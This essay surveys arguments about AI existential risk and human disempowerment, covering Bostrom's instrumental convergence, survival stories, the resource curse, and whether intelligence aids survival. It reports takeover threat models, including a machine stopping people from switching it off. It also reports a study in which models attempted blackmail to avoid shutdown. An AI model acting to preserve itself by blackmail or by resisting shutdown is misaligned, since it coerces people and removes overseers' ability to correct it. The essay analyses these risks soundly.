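Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Sauchelli explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that being much better than people at achieving ends doesn't bring the wisdom to avoid disastrous ones. For example, programmers can use much the same search methods for chess and for losing chess, in which a player wins by getting rid of all their own pieces.

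Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and want to do it. But wanting to do it requires more than intelligence, because someone can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

Bostrom also claims that machines with very different goals would benefit from the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goals and gathering resources. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will get further with more computers and electricity, and will stop calculating if someone switches it off. The same is true of a machine that looks for new drugs.

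Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this claim for simple mathematical environments. In a simple analogy, an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to three, and it can end up in only one room. If its goal ranks the four rooms at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. For most goals, the second door is therefore the better choice because it leaves more options open. Money, energy and computers also give an agent more options.

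A machine with a goal unrelated to people would have reasons to take resources they need, such as land and energy, and to stop them from interfering, for example by switching it off, even if it had nothing against them. If it were also far more capable than people, they couldn't prevent this. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of this argument in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction to follow.

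The argument's weakest step is from possible goals to likely ones. Almost any goal may be possible, but companies train their models to behave in particular ways, and the argument needs evidence that this training will fail. Goals can also be modest. A machine that only has to calculate a thousand digits of pi has little use for a second computer, although Bostrom answers that it might use one to check its work.

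There is some evidence of such failures. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, although nobody had told the models to protect themselves. The figure doesn't show how AI behaves in ordinary use, because the researchers had left the model few other ways to stay in operation and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

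Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether people are useful. A machine that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to wait before acting against them, but no reason to leave them in charge.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for disaster to two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask how each premise could turn out to be false, and describe four "survival stories":

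| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau** | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving fast, and even AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous |
| **Cultural plateau** | Humanity bans the research | The whole world must agree, though each country would gain from advanced AI |
| **Alignment** | The AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce, and people plan to control AI, so their goals are likely to conflict |
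| **Oversight** | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

In either kind of plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful. In the alignment and oversight stories it does, but people survive anyway. The three philosophers compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, because a disaster has to get through a hole in every slice. If each story had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of disaster would be:

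0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be about 66%. These percentages are only illustrations, and the failures may not be independent. A race between countries could prevent a ban and also lead companies to neglect oversight, which would make disaster more likely than if the failures were independent.

The result also depends on the length of the period. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years, long enough for even a small yearly risk to add up. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. But the yearly risk might fall, since people could use what they learned in the first century to improve the safeguards.

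They count humanity as not surviving if it dies out, if its population stays drastically lower for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity still survives, on their definition, if AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, although people would have lost their power. Mountain gorillas in a guarded park are in a similar position, because their safety depends on the guards.

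For now, AI's unreliability makes a sudden takeover harder. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents are much more capable than dependable, but that this obstacle to a takeover won't last because people will make AI dependable, mostly by reorganising human work around it. Skorburg worries more about that reorganisation than about a rebellion by AI.

### Institutions that need people

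People could lose power through economic change without any machine trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). CBS News has since covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

The argument begins with the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. It is easy to overlook how much this matters, because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need people.

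Companies produce what people can afford to buy, and most people's money comes from wages. If AI does the work instead, more of the money goes to the AI's owners, and companies produce what those owners want. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public education and voting rights to this need. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of machines would refuse only if its makers had designed it to.

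**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear with them. AI systems can write and pass on ideas themselves, so they could keep a harmful one alive. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training material, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

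One institution may fail to correct another. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, the companies could use their profits to lobby against the tax. Even if the plan worked, citizens would depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state instead of solving it.

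Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but direct a shrinking share of what the economy produces. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, although their communities have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford food, and humanity could eventually die out.

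Relative disempowerment is much easier to believe than starvation. People would starve in an enormously rich economy only if owners, governments and charities all let it happen. In Restrepo's example, with a million units of compute, everyone's wages together came to 0.1% of output, so replacing them would cost the owners almost nothing. The low cost makes generosity more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Protecting every gorilla would also cost people a tiny share of their income, yet people have let most of the Grauer's gorillas die.

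### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out conflict, since each change makes the next one worse and nobody pushes back effectively. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If a bank's customers expect it to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, people who fear losing their place to AI could strike, riot or vote for bans well before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

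The objection is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer that pressure in one institution spreads to the others. But resistance spreads in the same way. For example, a successful strike can lead to a new law, which can then change what companies build.

But resistance can fail, and it probably gets harder with time. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, which gives its government a reason to give in to the companies. People therefore have the most power to set the terms before machines can do their jobs, when the danger is hardest to see.

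### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI to oil wealth. People in countries that get most of their money from oil or minerals often end up poorer and less free than people in countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler who can sell oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, and so has little reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with labour-replacing AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

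Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to drill, keep records and serve in the army. AI wouldn't run out, and could eventually do all those jobs. They also answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to fund schools.

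The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It has also had long wars, so its poverty can't be blamed on minerals alone. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison. Both were very poor around 1970, had long-serving autocrats, and later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

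Rulers with similar oil incomes can therefore treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the source of these figures, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers had reason to fear a revolt and built a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would sway a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down an uprising with drones. They use the Bronze Age to show how weapons affect who rules. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Once armies could equip large numbers of men with iron, power spread more widely.

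Political scientists also dispute the resource curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them less democratic. Many oil states were poor and badly governed before anyone found oil, so it is hard to tell whether oil caused their problems.

### Norway and Qatar

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it remains a stable democracy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the honest officials, working courts and free newspapers Norway had before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

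OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* also credits Norway's institutions and policies. But it adds that Chile, which has vast copper deposits and a very different history, escaped the curse too, so a country may not have to resemble Norway to escape it. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support a different version of the curse, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing.

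OMFIF's *Is Norway too rich for its own good?* describes a dispute over whether oil wealth has held back Norway's productivity. Any such harm would matter less in an economy where machines did the work.

Norway is an encouraging example, but it doesn't show what happens to people nobody needs. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still teach children, staff hospitals and defend the border.

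Qatar comes closer, because its economy could get by with very little work from its citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and hold more than nine in ten jobs. Citizens receive free healthcare and education and often well-paid government posts, while many of the foreigners who do the hard work have low wages and few rights. Neither group can vote out the ruling family. If usefulness were the main source of power, the migrant workers would have more power than the citizens. Legal status matters more than usefulness here, and the ruler's need for loyal citizens probably matters too.

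This suggests that people can stop being useful without losing their income. It is less reassuring about power, since Qatari citizens live well largely because their rulers choose to share the money.

### Rights that don't depend on work

An obvious reply to both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* is that property and votes don't depend on productivity. A retired shareholder receives the same dividend per share as a working one, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If people own enough of the machines, or can vote to tax them, they could live well without anyone needing their work. The owners of AI companies also have a reason to respect other people's property, because a government that can seize a pensioner's shares could also seize theirs.

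But rights need someone to enforce them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. In 1838 the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave anyway, and thousands died. Settlers wanted the land and did not need the Cherokee to work it, and the Cherokee had no vote with which to defend the ruling. If humans kept the vote, they would start from a much stronger position, provided elections still decided what governments did.

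Another reply is that rich societies support pensioners and children without expecting them to work. Self-interest explains part of this, since children will work later and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. But it can't explain why the same societies care for people with severe disabilities who have never worked and never will, so people evidently support others for reasons besides usefulness.

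But all these groups depend on working adults who care about them or who expect to need the same help. If nobody worked, support would have to come from the machines, from their owners or from a government that human voters still controlled. Pensioners are a good precedent for humanity only in the last case, because they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

### Would obedient AI keep people in charge?

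If AI did what people wanted, it could help them keep their power. Each voter could have an AI adviser that read every proposed law, explained its effects and warned of any that would weaken elections. AI could also help millions of people reach agreements they would never have time to negotiate themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient AI systems can still produce a society that neglects people. An AI working faithfully for a company may lobby for cheaper electricity for data centres, and one working for the army may recommend replacing soldiers. Together they leave ordinary people with less influence. Drago and Laine think AI may eventually improve cooperation, but expect it to replace workers first.

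Much depends on whose wishes the AI follows. Obedience would be a good answer to Bostrom's argument, where the danger comes from a machine with its own goals. On the economic route, obedience could make things worse, because a ruler with perfectly obedient machines no longer needs the consent of soldiers or officials. Obedience would protect people's power if millions of them each controlled capable AI, or if the machines answered to courts and elected governments, but if a few people controlled nearly all the AI, it would protect only their power.

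As Norway's example suggests, people would be safer if they settled who owns and commands the machines before governments and companies stopped needing people. Drago and Laine also consider the hope that AI will create so much abundance that power no longer matters. They accept that abundance would make the loss of power less harmful, but point out that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. People who were comfortable but powerless would have no way to object if the arrangement changed.

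### Does intelligence decide which species lasts?

Both routes assume that intelligence, or at least the ability to do what intelligent beings do, gives its owner a lasting advantage. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that the history of life gives little support for this assumption. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, both without anything like general intelligence.

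Mass extinctions didn't favour intelligence either. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. Small animals that could eat many foods and shelter underground or in water tended to survive. Mammals survived because they had these traits, and their brains grew larger only afterwards. A large brain can help an individual and still endanger its species. Klotz cites research finding that birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die, and other research finding that large-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly.

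Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. An artificial general intelligence might run the same risk, even if its goals matched ours, because its powers could outgrow its ability to foresee their effects.

Klotz's comparison is less fair than it looks because it sets one species against whole groups of species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts only one or two million. Humans may also not be the first species to endanger themselves. Robert Kopp and colleagues (2005) proposed that oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed the methane that kept the early Earth warm and froze most of the planet, which must have killed many cyanobacteria.

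Klotz accepts several other limits. Our species' record of 300,000 years is very short, people can pass on knowledge of danger much faster than genes change, and we notice ancient lineages that survived but not the many that died out. Machines may also differ from animals in ways that matter. The objection Klotz finds strongest is that intelligence could prevent an extinction. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. No other species has done anything similar, though this is only a beginning, since the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was roughly 10 kilometres wide.

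The fossil record is good evidence that a species can last without intelligence, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare against a more intelligent rival, which is the subject of Bostrom's argument. Horseshoe crabs had no such rival for most of their history.

After 450 million years, horseshoe crabs now depend partly on human decisions for their survival, as gorillas do. Being useful to people has made their position worse. Fishermen catch them for bait, and drug companies use their blood to test injections for bacterial toxins. Some crabs die from the bleeding. Since 2025, US drug-testing standards have accepted a synthetic substitute for the blood, and the crabs will be safer if it makes them obsolete.
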